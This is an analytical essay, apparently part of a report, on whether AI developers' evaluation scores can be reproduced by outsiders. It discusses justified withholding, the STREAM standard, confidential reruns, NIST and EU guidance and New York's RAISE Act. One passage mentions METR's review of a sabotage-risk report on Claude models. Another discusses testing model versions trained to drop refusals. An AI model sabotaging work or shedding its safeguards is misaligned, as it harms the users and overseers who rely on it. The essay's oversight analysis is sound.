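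In the LLaMA, Gemini and o3 cases, the outsiders' scores were all lower than the developers'. People are more likely to complain about a lower score than a higher one, so the pattern doesn't prove much. But developers also have a reason to choose favourable conditions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun an evaluation under different conditions to raise a score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". The resulting score can be accurate but misleading. If a developer runs a test ten times and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best run will be about 2.3 points above the average. If the developer reports only that run, outsiders will usually get a lower score.

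Readers can also consider how the developer responds. The developer has the records and can answer some questions with almost no effort, such as which 180 problems it used. If it won't answer them, readers have good reason to rely less on its score, though they still can't call the score false.

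## Which reasons for withholding an evaluation should be accepted?

A developer may have a good reason to withhold its test or its records. The questions might describe how to make a toxin, or another company might own them. The last clause on reproducibility in the 2023 index says a developer's justification "may be sufficient" to earn the point. But the index measures disclosure, so a developer can earn the point for an evaluation whose score no outsider has checked.

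The clause conflates whether a developer is right to withhold something with whether it deserves credit for reproducibility. A developer is right to keep a list of little-known pathogens private, but withholding the list doesn't help anyone check the developer's score.

### What scorers have accepted

The overall results show little sign that companies have earned many reproducibility points by justifying what they withheld. In 2023, no developer got the point for mitigations, so either nobody offered a justification or the scorers rejected it. Developers that got the point for capabilities could have earned it with a standard benchmark or an accepted justification. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't get the point for reproducible risk evaluations, so any reasons they had for withholding material weren't enough to earn it.

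The 2025 index has looser scoring on other subjects. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes the scorers' notes, and under several of them a company can earn a point by giving an explanation.

| Subject | Explanation that can earn the point |
|---|---|
| Payment for licensed training data | A contract forbids the company to disclose it |
| Conditions of the people who produce data | The company doesn't know them |
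| Energy, carbon emissions and water used in training | Another party has the information, and the company explains what it lacks and why |
| Outside access to the training data | The company justifies withholding narrow parts of the data |

Wan and colleagues explain their policy on contracts using cases in which another party holds the information. The note on licensed data goes further by including what a company pays, which the company certainly knows. The table does not include any evaluations among its subjects.

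OpenAI gave none of these explanations. It answered "Not disclosed" on each subject and scored zero. If the first three explanations in the table had been true of OpenAI, it would have earned five points by giving them, without disclosing any figures. OpenAI got at most three of the 34 points for the resources that go into a model, so those five points could have more than doubled its score there.

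Writer, which sells AI to businesses, seems to have benefited from this kind of explanation. It earned all five points for data on how people use its model, although Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on the amount of use. Writer and IBM had explained that they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models. So Writer probably earned at least one of its points for an explanation, but a reader who sees a score of 100% would assume Writer had published the figures.

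A company that cites security as a reason for withholding information may still disclose more when asked for specific facts. Anthropic and Google both cited security for some information they withheld, but they described their measures against the theft of model weights well enough to earn the point for that item. Eight of the 13 companies earned it in 2025. Wan and colleagues think a company can give this much detail with little or no loss of security. When a company withholds an evaluation on security grounds, scorers should likewise ask exactly which part is too sensitive to release.

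### Dangerous content

The best reason for withholding test items is that they could help someone hurt people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of information that could be too dangerous to publish: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and details of specific pathogens that aren't widely known. The answer key may be more dangerous than the questions because it contains methods that work. The model's stored answers can be just as dangerous, so the public may not be able to recompute the score from them.

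The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold parts of a biology test, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the protocol. Knowing the number of questions, the model version, the temperature or the token limit wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A list of which questions the model got right is usually harmless too.

OpenAI's system card for o3 includes a version of ProtocolQA, a published benchmark of questions about laboratory protocols. OpenAI made the multiple-choice questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders can't follow such changes unless the developer documents them well. Since the original questions were public, OpenAI could probably have published the reworded questions and its grading instructions without much additional risk.

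Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a more difficult case, a controlled trial of how much AI helps people acquire and plan to use biological weapons. The participants' plans could be dangerous to publish, as could a marking scheme that lists the steps of a successful plan. Anthropic could still publish the number of participants, their qualifications, how it assigned them to groups, how long they had and the marks in each group. Outsiders could then recompute the average effect from the marks, though they would have to trust the graders.

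A cyber evaluation item that relies on an unpatched flaw in widely used software should stay private until users have had time to install a fix. After that, the developer has much less reason to withhold it. A test doesn't need to be secret just because it concerns hacking. For example, one of Anthropic's system cards includes CyberGym, a public benchmark based on known software flaws, among its ordinary capability tests.

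If only some items are dangerous, the developer can publish the rest with a separate score. Let *h* be the share of items it withholds and *p* the model's score on the public ones. Even if outsiders disbelieve everything the developer reports about the hidden items, the overall score must satisfy

$$(1-h)p \le \text{overall score} \le (1-h)p + h.$$

Suppose a developer reports 70% on 300 questions and withholds the 40 most dangerous. If outsiders confirm that the model gets 182 of the other 260 right, its overall score must be between 60.7% and 74%. The width of that range equals the share of questions withheld, here about 13%, so if the developer withheld all 300, the score could be anywhere from 0% to 100% as far as outsiders could confirm.

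### How STREAM handles sensitive detail

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. One co-author, Rishi Bommasani, also led the 2023 transparency index. The standard has 28 criteria, which range from the threat a test addresses to the conclusions the developer draws. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise.

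The criteria most relevant to reproduction require a lot of detail about the protocol, while allowing the developer to leave out some sensitive parts.

| Subject | Needed for full marks | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The number of items, how the developer chose any subset, and an example with an answer | Dangerous parts of the example |
| Human grading | The graders' number, qualifications, recruitment, instructions and level of agreement | Anything likely to identify a grader |
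| Grading by a model | The model, any changes to it, an example prompt and a comparison with other graders | Parts of the prompt |
| Model version | The versions tested, their safeguards, and how their abilities compare with the released model's | Methods of defeating the safeguards |
| Settings | Prompts, tools, scaffold, sampling settings, and time or token limits | Sensitive techniques |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics, their uncertainty and the number of runs | – |

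In one of their invented examples, the test question asks for a laboratory protocol involving an unnamed pathogen. In the answer, labels replace about 600 words of method and about 450 words on containment. The example lists the question's difficulty as the 54th percentile of the test. A reader can tell what kind of answer the test requires and roughly how long it should be, but couldn't grade one.

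A developer that omits sensitive information can keep its marks if its report confirms that it gave that information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. The independent party must also provide an attestation, a statement about what it received. This is a clear improvement on the 2023 index, where the developer only has to persuade a scorer, because a second organisation has seen the information and vouched for something about it.

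But the attestation doesn't have to confirm the score. An institute that never ran the model could truthfully state that it had received the full prompts and found them thorough. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the model version, scaffold or test may be private. They also say STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well.

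The developer also largely decides what counts as sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues flag some likely cases but let developers use attestations whenever they reasonably believe disclosure would be against the public interest. They also say the standard shouldn't force developers to reveal proprietary methods, but protecting those methods is a much weaker reason for withholding details than preventing an attack. An attestation would be more useful if it stated whether the independent party agreed that the omitted details were dangerous.

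### Contamination and personal data

A developer that wants to keep test items out of training data has to withhold the questions and answers. It can still publish the code, the prompt template, the settings and a result for each item. It can also release a random part of the test, as *Excess Separability* recommends, or let a custodian run the rest.

Secret test questions can be released safely once the developer stops using the test, whereas a recipe for a toxin remains dangerous. The developer should therefore say when it will release the questions, for example when it replaces the test or after two years. Otherwise, it could withhold them indefinitely by saying that it might use them again. After the release, outsiders could check the old score if the developer has kept the model available or stored its answers.

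Personal data is a good reason to withhold items based on medical records, customer messages or other private documents. Removing the names may not be enough, since a rare illness and a small town can together identify a patient. But personal data doesn't justify withholding the protocol, or anything about the graders except their identities. A hospital that holds the records could run the model on its own computers, or send it prompts through a service approved for patient data, and publish the score. If the developer writes fictional records as a public substitute, it should publish reference models' scores on both the real and fictional sets.

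### Contracts with other companies

A developer may license a test from a firm that forbids it to share the questions. The developer is right to keep its promise, but it chose to sign the contract, run the evaluation and publish the score. It also has the questions, whereas a developer that doesn't disclose energy data may never have received the figures from its cloud provider.

A developer that cites a contract as its reason should at least name the test's owner and the information that the contract covers. Outsiders can then ask the owner for a licence or a rerun. If anyone can buy the test for $5,000, outsiders can reproduce the evaluation by paying for it, and the developer doesn't need to justify withholding the test. If the owner won't license the test to anyone else, it can still run the test on the model again, though it may be reluctant to embarrass a customer.

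A contract can also forbid the developer from publishing its settings or its results for each item. Scorers should be more sceptical of this reason, because that information is mostly the developer's own and it could have negotiated the right to release it. If scorers accept every contractual restriction, a developer can create its own excuse by signing a contract before it runs the test.

### Models without safeguards

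Developers sometimes test a version of a model that they have trained not to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide the model's capabilities. They have good reason not to release this version to the public. That reason is weaker when they release the ordinary version's weights, because outsiders may be able to train away its refusals themselves.

When a developer reports a score for an unrestricted version of its model, it has to withhold only that version, and the test may be entirely public. The developer can publish the released version's score on the same questions and the number it refused. Outsiders can confirm those figures and use them as a rough check on the unrestricted version's score. Suppose the released version answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30. If the two versions differ only in their refusals, the unrestricted one can score at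 most 70%. A reported score of 65% would be plausible, but 80% would mean that the versions also differed in some other way.

This check is only approximate because removing safeguards can affect a model's other abilities. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model card in which the released model, which had safeguards, scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. A released model's score is therefore not always a minimum for the unrestricted version's score.

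An independent organisation could test the unrestricted version on the developer's servers, so the weights wouldn't have to leave the company. To check a claim about how well a mitigation works, it would need to test both the restricted and unrestricted versions.

### Cost and trade secrets

A rerun may cost an outsider tens of thousands of dollars, but that cost does not justify withholding the protocol. An expensive evaluation can still be reproducible. A university or company may eventually pay for a full rerun, and outsiders can rerun a random sample of the items for less.

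The effort of reporting is a slightly better excuse. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write model reports under intense time pressure, and one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report for the index. But McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to require little more effort than a rigorous evaluation already does. They found that a few sentences are enough for many of its criteria, and they provide a three-page template. A developer that has time to run a test and advertise the score should usually have time to write down the test's settings.

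Cost matters more for a trial like Anthropic's, since an outsider would have to recruit new participants. The developer can't make recruitment cheap, but it can release enough anonymous data for others to check the calculations. A scorer could reasonably accept cost as a reason nobody has repeated the trial, but not as a reason for withholding those data.

Trade secrecy is the weakest of these reasons for giving a developer credit. Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies often claim that information is proprietary or that publishing it would harm their market position. This is sometimes true. For example, a scaffold that makes a model much better at programming could be valuable to competitors. The company is entitled to keep the scaffold private, but giving it a reproducibility point for a score that depends on that scaffold doesn't help customers. The company could have an independent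 firm run the scaffold under a confidentiality agreement.

Another company declined to take part in the 2025 index because it thought this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a business that sells to enterprises. That is hard to believe, because the three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to enterprises.

### Do excuses reward secrecy?

A developer can write a justification for withholding a test in a few minutes, while preparing the test for release might take weeks and expose embarrassing mistakes. If both earn one point under the justification clause, the developer has a reason to keep the test private. A scorer also can't easily tell whether the justification is true. For example, deciding whether 300 biology questions are too dangerous to publish requires reading them and knowing a good deal of biology.

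OpenAI did not use the explanations available to it in 2025, which suggests that companies don't always pursue the index's reproducibility points. But they would have more incentive to do so if customers or regulators started to rely on the index. A developer whose sales depended on a point would look for any acceptable excuse.

Defenders of the clause can reply that a strict rule penalises responsible developers. Suppose one developer runs only a public test of social bias and releases its code, while another runs a careful private test on biological weapons. Only the first could earn the 2025 point for reproducible risk evaluations. The second might then drop its test or publish material it ought to keep private.

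This is a serious worry, but the penalty in the 2025 index is small. Anthropic and OpenAI still earned three of the five points for risks, because companies also get points for running risk evaluations and disclosing who else tested the model. Google earned one. Companies that tested for risks lost only one point under the strict rule, and companies that hadn't tested at all didn't get that point either.

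The reply shows that scorers shouldn't treat responsible withholding as misconduct, but it doesn't justify describing a secret evaluation as reproducible. Scorers could accept the developer's reason without awarding the point for reproducibility, then give separate credit if someone independent has checked the result. Developers could then get recognition without publishing dangerous material, but they would get no credit for giving a reason alone.

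### Substitutes for public reproduction

Releasing a redacted sample puts very little burden on a responsible developer, less than any other substitute for the full test. It helps readers judge what the test is about, and an expert may notice that the questions are too easy or the marking too generous. But readers can't rerun a question with its important parts missing, and the developer chooses which question they see. They also can't build a reasonable copy of a 300-question test from one redacted example. A sample therefore does almost nothing to answer the objection about secrecy.

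A confidential spot check is stronger. The developer stores the model's answers and publishes a hash of the file to expose any later changes. An independent expert then chooses some items at random and marks those answers again. Suppose the developer has wrongly marked 15 of 300 answers as correct, which raises its score by five points. If the expert checks 60 items, the chance of finding at least one of the 15 is

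$$1-\frac{\binom{285}{60}}{\binom{300}{60}} \approx 0.97.$$

Only a fifth of the dangerous material has to leave the developer's computers, or none if the expert works in the developer's offices. The check can't show that the answers came from the named model, and a single wrong mark may be an innocent mistake, but the check would catch most large scoring errors.

In a confidential rerun, the independent organisation also gets access to the model and collects new answers. It can compare these with the developer's answers item by item without publishing either set. Its public statement should name the model version, give both scores and the margin of agreement it set beforehand, and list anything it couldn't examine. It should also be free to publish a disagreement without the developer's permission, because otherwise readers would hear only about reruns that matched the developer's results.

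External testers don't always rerun the developer's evaluations. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm the company's safety claims or provide additional evidence. OpenAI's *deep research* system card describes work with external red teamers, people who look for ways to make a model behave badly. They might discover a danger that OpenAI's own tests missed, but readers still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had scored those tests correctly.

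A reviewer can also examine a developer's argument without repeating its tests. Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how confidential access can help outsiders judge a developer's reasons for withholding information, because a reviewer who sees both drafts can tell whether the redactions cover sensitive details or merely embarrassing ones. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk, but its agreement doesn't show that rerunning the tests would produce the same numbers.

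Readers also need to know who did the checking. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as organisations it has worked with. It says it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide which findings to include. Another company in the survey preferred not to name its testers. Readers can't judge whether an anonymous tester is independent or competent, so a check by one shouldn't earn credit.

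Government institutes are probably best placed to rerun the most dangerous tests, because they can employ people with security clearances and don't depend on an AI company for income. But a government may want its own country's companies to succeed, or may keep an unfavourable result secret for security reasons. An institute may also prefer to run its own tests, which could be more useful for public safety but wouldn't check the developer's published score.

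Few people can take part in any confidential check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many evaluation details with organisations such as national safety institutes. It argues that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. An institute can confirm a score and still miss a flaw that an outside specialist would have noticed in a published protocol. The developer should therefore publish whatever it safely can, even when an institute has seen everything.

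An index could record these differences with four labels in place of a single yes or no.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Publicly reproducible | Outsiders have what they need to repeat the evaluation |
| Confirmed in confidence | A named independent organisation has rerun it and published whether the scores agree |
| Withheld for an accepted reason | The developer has released everything except the sensitive part, but nobody independent has confirmed the score |
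| Withheld | The developer has given no reason, or one that covers much more than it needs to |

The labels are a proposal, and scorers would still disagree about some reasons for withholding. But a reader could see at once whether anyone outside the company had checked the result. A developer whose test questions are dangerous could earn the second label without publishing any of them, which would give it a reason to pay for an independent rerun.

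## Is there an agreed standard?

In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that no authoritative or consensus standard existed for external reproducibility. That is still true in October 2026. Governments and researchers have since published a lot of guidance, and much of it lists the same facts for evaluators to record. But they don't agree on whether anyone has to publish those facts, how large a gap between two results needs explaining, or when a developer may keep its test secret.

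*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". The page announced a voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, and NIST asked readers which of the draft's practices were established and which were still emerging. Comments closed on 31 March. Guidance that ten governments' evaluators issued in July still linked to the January draft.

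### Rules for scientific papers

ACM's badge for reproduced results requires a different team to repeat the work with the author's materials. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, instead has its authors complete a checklist that covers reproducibility.

Both schemes apply to papers, but most of the scores discussed so far first appeared in launch posts and system cards, which a developer can publish without submitting anything to a conference or journal.

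### Guidance for evaluators

The most widely endorsed guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It wrote the document for third-party evaluators who run existing tests, and drew heavily on NIST's draft.

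Its advice on records is good. Evaluators should note the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings, and keep complete logs of the outputs from the model and any judge model. They should also record each prompt change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. These records would include most of what the earlier specimen disclosure contains. However, the network asks evaluators only to keep the logs, not to publish them.

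The advice on discrepancies is much weaker. Providers sometimes serve a faulty or cheaper version of a model, so the International Network advises evaluators to check that their early results are "broadly consistent" with the developer's scores, and to investigate "substantial discrepancies". It doesn't quantify either phrase. It also recommends doing this check on the exploratory items, and suggests having only two to five of them. A check that small can catch a completely broken setup but not much else. With five items, a model whose true score is 80% will get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. If a fault has cut its true score to 60%, it will still get four or five right about a third of the time.

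Bommasani and colleagues intended the check in the 2023 index to let outsiders question the developer's number, whereas the network uses that number to find faults in the outsider's setup. The setup is often the right place to look first, as the LLaMA case showed, but an evaluator who adjusts it until the result matches the developer's score hasn't independently confirmed that score.

The International Network advises evaluators to try out prompts on separate items from the ones they report on, which makes a score less likely to be inflated but harder to check. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, though it adds that the number of items matters more than the percentage. On a 500-item test, that leaves only 100 to 150 items for the reported score. For a score of 80%, the standard error would be between 3.3 and 4 points instead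 of 1.8. An outsider would also need to know which items the evaluator held back, and the network tells evaluators to document this.

NIST has published AI 800-3, a statistical companion to its draft. NIST tried the companion's method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and reports that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. This would help an evaluator estimate how much of a gap between results could be due to chance, though the evaluator would still have to decide how large a difference matters.

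### A possible ISO standard

NIST is also drafting a document that could become an international standard. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing datasets and models to the public. After revising the draft, NIST will submit it to the committee that represents the US in a joint body of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. If both the committee and the joint body accept the project, its members will negotiate the text in the usual way, and NIST expects to be one of many participants. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

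The model template has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is compulsory. The optional evaluation field may include descriptions of test protocols and datasets, numerical results and an analysis of risks, but a developer could conform without describing any tests. The draft also includes a more detailed default version, which organisations can modify or replace.

The compulsory field would still help. In it, a developer must give enough information for readers to tell whether a particular model or dataset is the one described. If evaluators had followed that rule, nobody would have to guess which size of Llama 3.2 or which version of FrontierMath produced a score.

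NIST outlined a second draft standard in 2025, this one on testing. It described the document as an overarching framework for choosing suitable tests, meant to work alongside current and future ISO and IEC standards. The standard is therefore more likely to help an organisation plan an evaluation than to specify what a developer must disclose about one.

### Law in the EU and New York

The EU has gone further than NIST in requiring reproducibility. According to the International Network, the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies to show that their model evaluations are reproducible and valid. Batzner and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act as mandating reproducible risk assessments, but argue that evaluators' tools and reports lack even the basic standardisation these would need. If they are right, reproducibility is now a legal duty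 in the EU, although the field has not agreed how to demonstrate it.

Signing the code is voluntary. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on the 2025 transparency index, but mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. A company's signature was therefore not yet a good sign that outsiders could repeat its tests. The code was still new at the time, so this finding is weak evidence of its eventual effect.

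New York nearly required AI developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The requirement was in an earlier text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

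The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removes the replication requirement by replacing the earlier article with one that has no equivalent clause. Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The rules on summaries therefore don't apply to an ordinary MMLU score.

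Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul's stated objection to the original bill was that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was criticizing the whole bill and may not have had the replication clause in mind. But the clause has the same weakness as the 2023 index, because nobody can say in advance how much detail is enough. The legislature could have fixed this by listing the required details, as the specimen disclosure does, but it instead brought the act into line with California's law on frontier AI.

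The final act also omits the third-party audit requirement that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original figures as $10 million and $30 million.

Under the act, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which makes this rule better than the justification clause in the 2023 index. But the act doesn't expressly give anyone the right to inspect that text, and a developer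 can redact to protect trade secrets as readily as to protect public safety.

The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An outsider who reran a safety test and got a very different result might therefore prompt an investigation. The discrepancy alone wouldn't prove a violation, because the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek fines, and the act gives outsiders no right to sue.

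### A common record format

Batzner and colleagues take a more practical approach in Every Eval Ever. They provide a schema, a fixed layout for storing results so that software can read them and people can compare them. The schema sets no rules for how to run a test or what to publish. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback during its development, and about 110 more gave looser comments.

Each record covers one run and has up to five parts:

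- the source of the result, including whether the developer or an independent party ran the test
- the model, and the service or software that ran it
- the settings, such as temperature and number of samples
- the scores, with their range, their uncertainty and whether a higher number is better
- an optional file with the prompt, answer and score for each item

The layout can prevent some simple mistakes. A score of 0.31 is poor on a coding test but good on a test of toxic language, so the record includes whether higher or lower scores are better. It also labels a developer's own result as "first party", so a reader who finds two scores for the same model can see who produced each. Once the repository accepts a record, nobody can quietly overwrite it, and contributors have to file corrections separately. A system like this would have made OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra easier to follow,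 since several scores in it changed within hours.

However, the Every Eval Ever software checks whether a record has the right layout, not whether it contains enough information for a rerun. Batzner and colleagues kept the compulsory fields to a minimum because a strict format would have shut out most existing results. Records usefully show which settings are unknown, but a record can pass with most settings missing. Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all the results in the repository were incomplete.

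The compromise seems right for an archive. Batzner and colleagues found 31 reporting formats across more than 22,000 models, and had collected over 200,000 results by May 2026. They also supply converters for the output of three popular harnesses, so evaluators who use those harnesses don't have to fill in a form by hand. An organisation that wanted a standard could use the same layout and make more fields compulsory.

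### The rules compared

| | ACM badge for reproduced results | International Network's guidance | NIST's documentation draft | New York's amended act | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | The author's own data | A record of which items the evaluator used for tuning and for the result | Optional description | Not mentioned | Optional file with every item |
| Protocol | The author's software and scripts | Model version, provider, code version and all settings | Optional description | Summaries of risk assessments | Fields for settings, which may be missing |
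| Discrepancies | Results must agree within a tolerance | Evaluators investigate "substantial" ones | No rule in the templates | No rule, but a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Both results stay on record |
| Exemptions | None in the definition | Agentic tests and several other kinds are out of scope | The developer can leave out evaluations | Redactions, with reasons | Missing information is allowed |
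| Who sees the material | The team that repeats the work | The evaluator, who keeps the logs | The public | The public, and a state office for risks from internal use | The public |
| Binding? | No | No | No | Yes, from 2027 | No |

Only New York's act is binding, and it requires summaries but doesn't list any protocol details they must include. ACM requires the most, but only from researchers who choose to apply for a badge. None of the five requires a developer to give the public everything needed to rerun an evaluation.

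### Telling the public and telling a regulator

A duty to publish lets anyone with the right knowledge find a mistake. A duty to report to a regulator can cover material that would be dangerous to publish, such as the questions in a biological weapons test. The regulator can also demand answers, which an outside researcher usually can't.

New York has both duties, but the state office doesn't get much more detail than the public. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom of information law. They cover a subject that the public reports may not, but a regulator could not use one to rerun a test.

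Suppose a developer tests its model on 300 private questions about biological weapons, concludes that the risk is acceptable, and publishes two paragraphs describing the test and the result. Readers can't check the result from that description, which is understandable given the subject. The state office can't either, and it has no duty to try. The original act would at least have ensured that records existed for someone to examine later.

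A third possibility is a duty to show the material to an independent auditor. The amended act requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but largely lets them decide what that involves. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticises this and claims that the new state office lacks the expertise it needs. The office doesn't exist to rerun benchmarks, so it could hire outside experts for the few cases that matter. But those experts could rerun a test only if the developer had kept proper records, which the act no longer requires.

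Reporting an evaluation to a regulator doesn't make it externally reproducible unless someone independent of the developer repeats it. If the regulator receives all the files but doesn't open them, the public knows no more about the score than before. The regulator should at least say whether it, or anyone it appointed, has repeated the test.

### Why agreement is hard

People use the same test for different purposes. Suppose a model scores 70% with the prompt used for every model and 80% with one written specially for it. A researcher comparing ten models probably wants the 70%, because all ten had the same instructions. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities wants the 80%, because a determined user would also try different prompts. Both scores can be fully reproducible. The International Network sensibly requires the same scoring for every model but lets the prompts and settings depend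 on the purpose of the test. An organisation that wrote one set of prompts into a standard would be choosing one purpose over the other.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, regulatory compliance and third-party credentialing. An insurer may care more about a model's worst answers than its average. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Worst-case performance and reliability would each need their own statistics, and a record complete enough to reproduce an average might not be enough to reproduce a figure for the worst 1% of answers.

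NIST doesn't think a single set of tests can suit everyone. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, starts from the premise that requirements and evaluation methods vary a lot between fields. It is meant to help organisations build their own assessments instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests", in the words of ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This is reasonable for a hospital or a bank that wants to know whether a model suits its work, but more evaluations will be unique to one organisation, with no public benchmark for outsiders to start from. A hospital and a bank could still report the same kinds of facts about completely different tests, so variety among tests is a weaker objection to a disclosure standard than it first appears.

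Agentic tests are a more serious obstacle because they have the most settings to disclose and the guidance covers them least. The International Network leaves them out of its document because they raise extra questions about scaffolds, reliability and agents' environments, and refers readers to NIST's draft and several other publications. Amironesei and Dunietz cover models but not whole AI systems, because they consider documentation practices for systems less mature. An agent's score measures a whole system, since it depends on the scaffold and tools as well as the model.

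A fixed protocol could also quickly become unfair or out of date. ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, discards the hidden reasoning that GPT-6 Astra can normally keep between moves. If a standards body had made that harness compulsory, developers could not have reported what their models can do with newer features. A standard for agents would probably have to let evaluators choose their own harness and specify what they must disclose about it.

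The hardest conflict is between openness and keeping test sets secure. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, to keep that data out of training. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, other organisations can supply the datasets, and NIST will start with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outsiders can't rerun these tests, even though NIST also encourages transparent, reproducible evaluation.

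A simple rule on secret test items would be difficult to write. NIST's own programme would not meet a standard that required public items. But if the standard exempted all secret tests, a developer could write 300 questions, keep them secret and claim the exemption. A workable rule would have to distinguish a test that an independent custodian holds from one that only the developer has seen.

### One minimum or several levels

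A single minimum standard would be easy to understand, because buyers would know what a developer had disclosed for any score that met it, without learning a scale. Developers couldn't pick the easiest of several levels and advertise it as compliance. A single minimum would also be simpler to enforce, like the 2025 index's rule on code and prompts. New York's legislators apparently saw these advantages, since the New York State Senate's text of the act opens with a statement that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary, but the act lets developers decide how much detail to put in their summaries.

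A minimum standard is hard to set. One that every developer can meet for every test may require very little, like the one compulsory field in NIST's model template. Requiring public code and test items would exclude the most dangerous tests, licensed tests and held-out sets. Developers might then publish fewer results, which would leave outsiders worse off than they are now with scores they can't fully check.

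A standard with several levels would allow for these differences. ACM already separates reproduction from replication, and STREAM gives half marks for partial disclosure. Another option is the "profile" proposed by Amironesei and Dunietz, which anyone can write to adapt their templates to a particular domain or level of risk. A profile can make an optional field compulsory, but not the reverse. For example, a profile for coding agents could require the scaffold, time limit and memory limit, while one for multiple-choice tests could require the prompt template and scoring method.

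Levels have drawbacks too. People who repeat a score tend to leave out its qualifications, as happened when Astra's 99.9% spread without the name of the harness. They would probably leave out a label such as "level 2" just as easily. If anyone can write a profile, a group of developers could also write a lenient one for themselves and truthfully say they comply with it.

The two approaches work best together. Every published score should come with a short record that a developer can complete even for a secret test. The record would name the exact model and test version, the number of items, the main settings, the number of attempts, the scoring method and who ran the test. It would also give the result for each item under an anonymous identifier and state which facts are missing. None of this reveals a test question, and most of it fits the layout of Every Eval Ever. Levels like the four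 labels proposed earlier, from publicly reproducible to withheld, would then describe only what outsiders have been able to do with the score.

No organisation has adopted this proposal. New York's new office could introduce part of it without new legislation, because the act lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could start by restoring the duty to keep records that a third party could use to repeat the test, and adding a list of what those records must contain.
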